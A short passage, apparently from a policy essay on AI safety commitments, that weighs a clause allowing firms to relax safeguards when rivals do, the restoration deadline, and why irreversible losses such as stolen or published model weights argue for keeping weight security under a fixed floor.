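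The clause works only if each firm records its old level and names the rival whose decline it is matching. It can also make A hesitate, because A restores its safeguards first and bears the cost alone until the others do the same. A short deadline, say 60 days, is therefore important, but the others need time to rehire staff and rebuild systems, and 60 days might not be enough.

Some relaxations cannot be undone. A company can switch its misuse filters back on, but it cannot take back model weights that thieves copied while security was weak, or that it published to keep up with a rival. A firm could therefore allow conditional relaxation only for safeguards it can restore, such as filters and usage limits, and put protection of its weights under the fixed floor. This would make the floor harder to meet, because strong security is among the safeguards that developers have found hardest to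 achieve.
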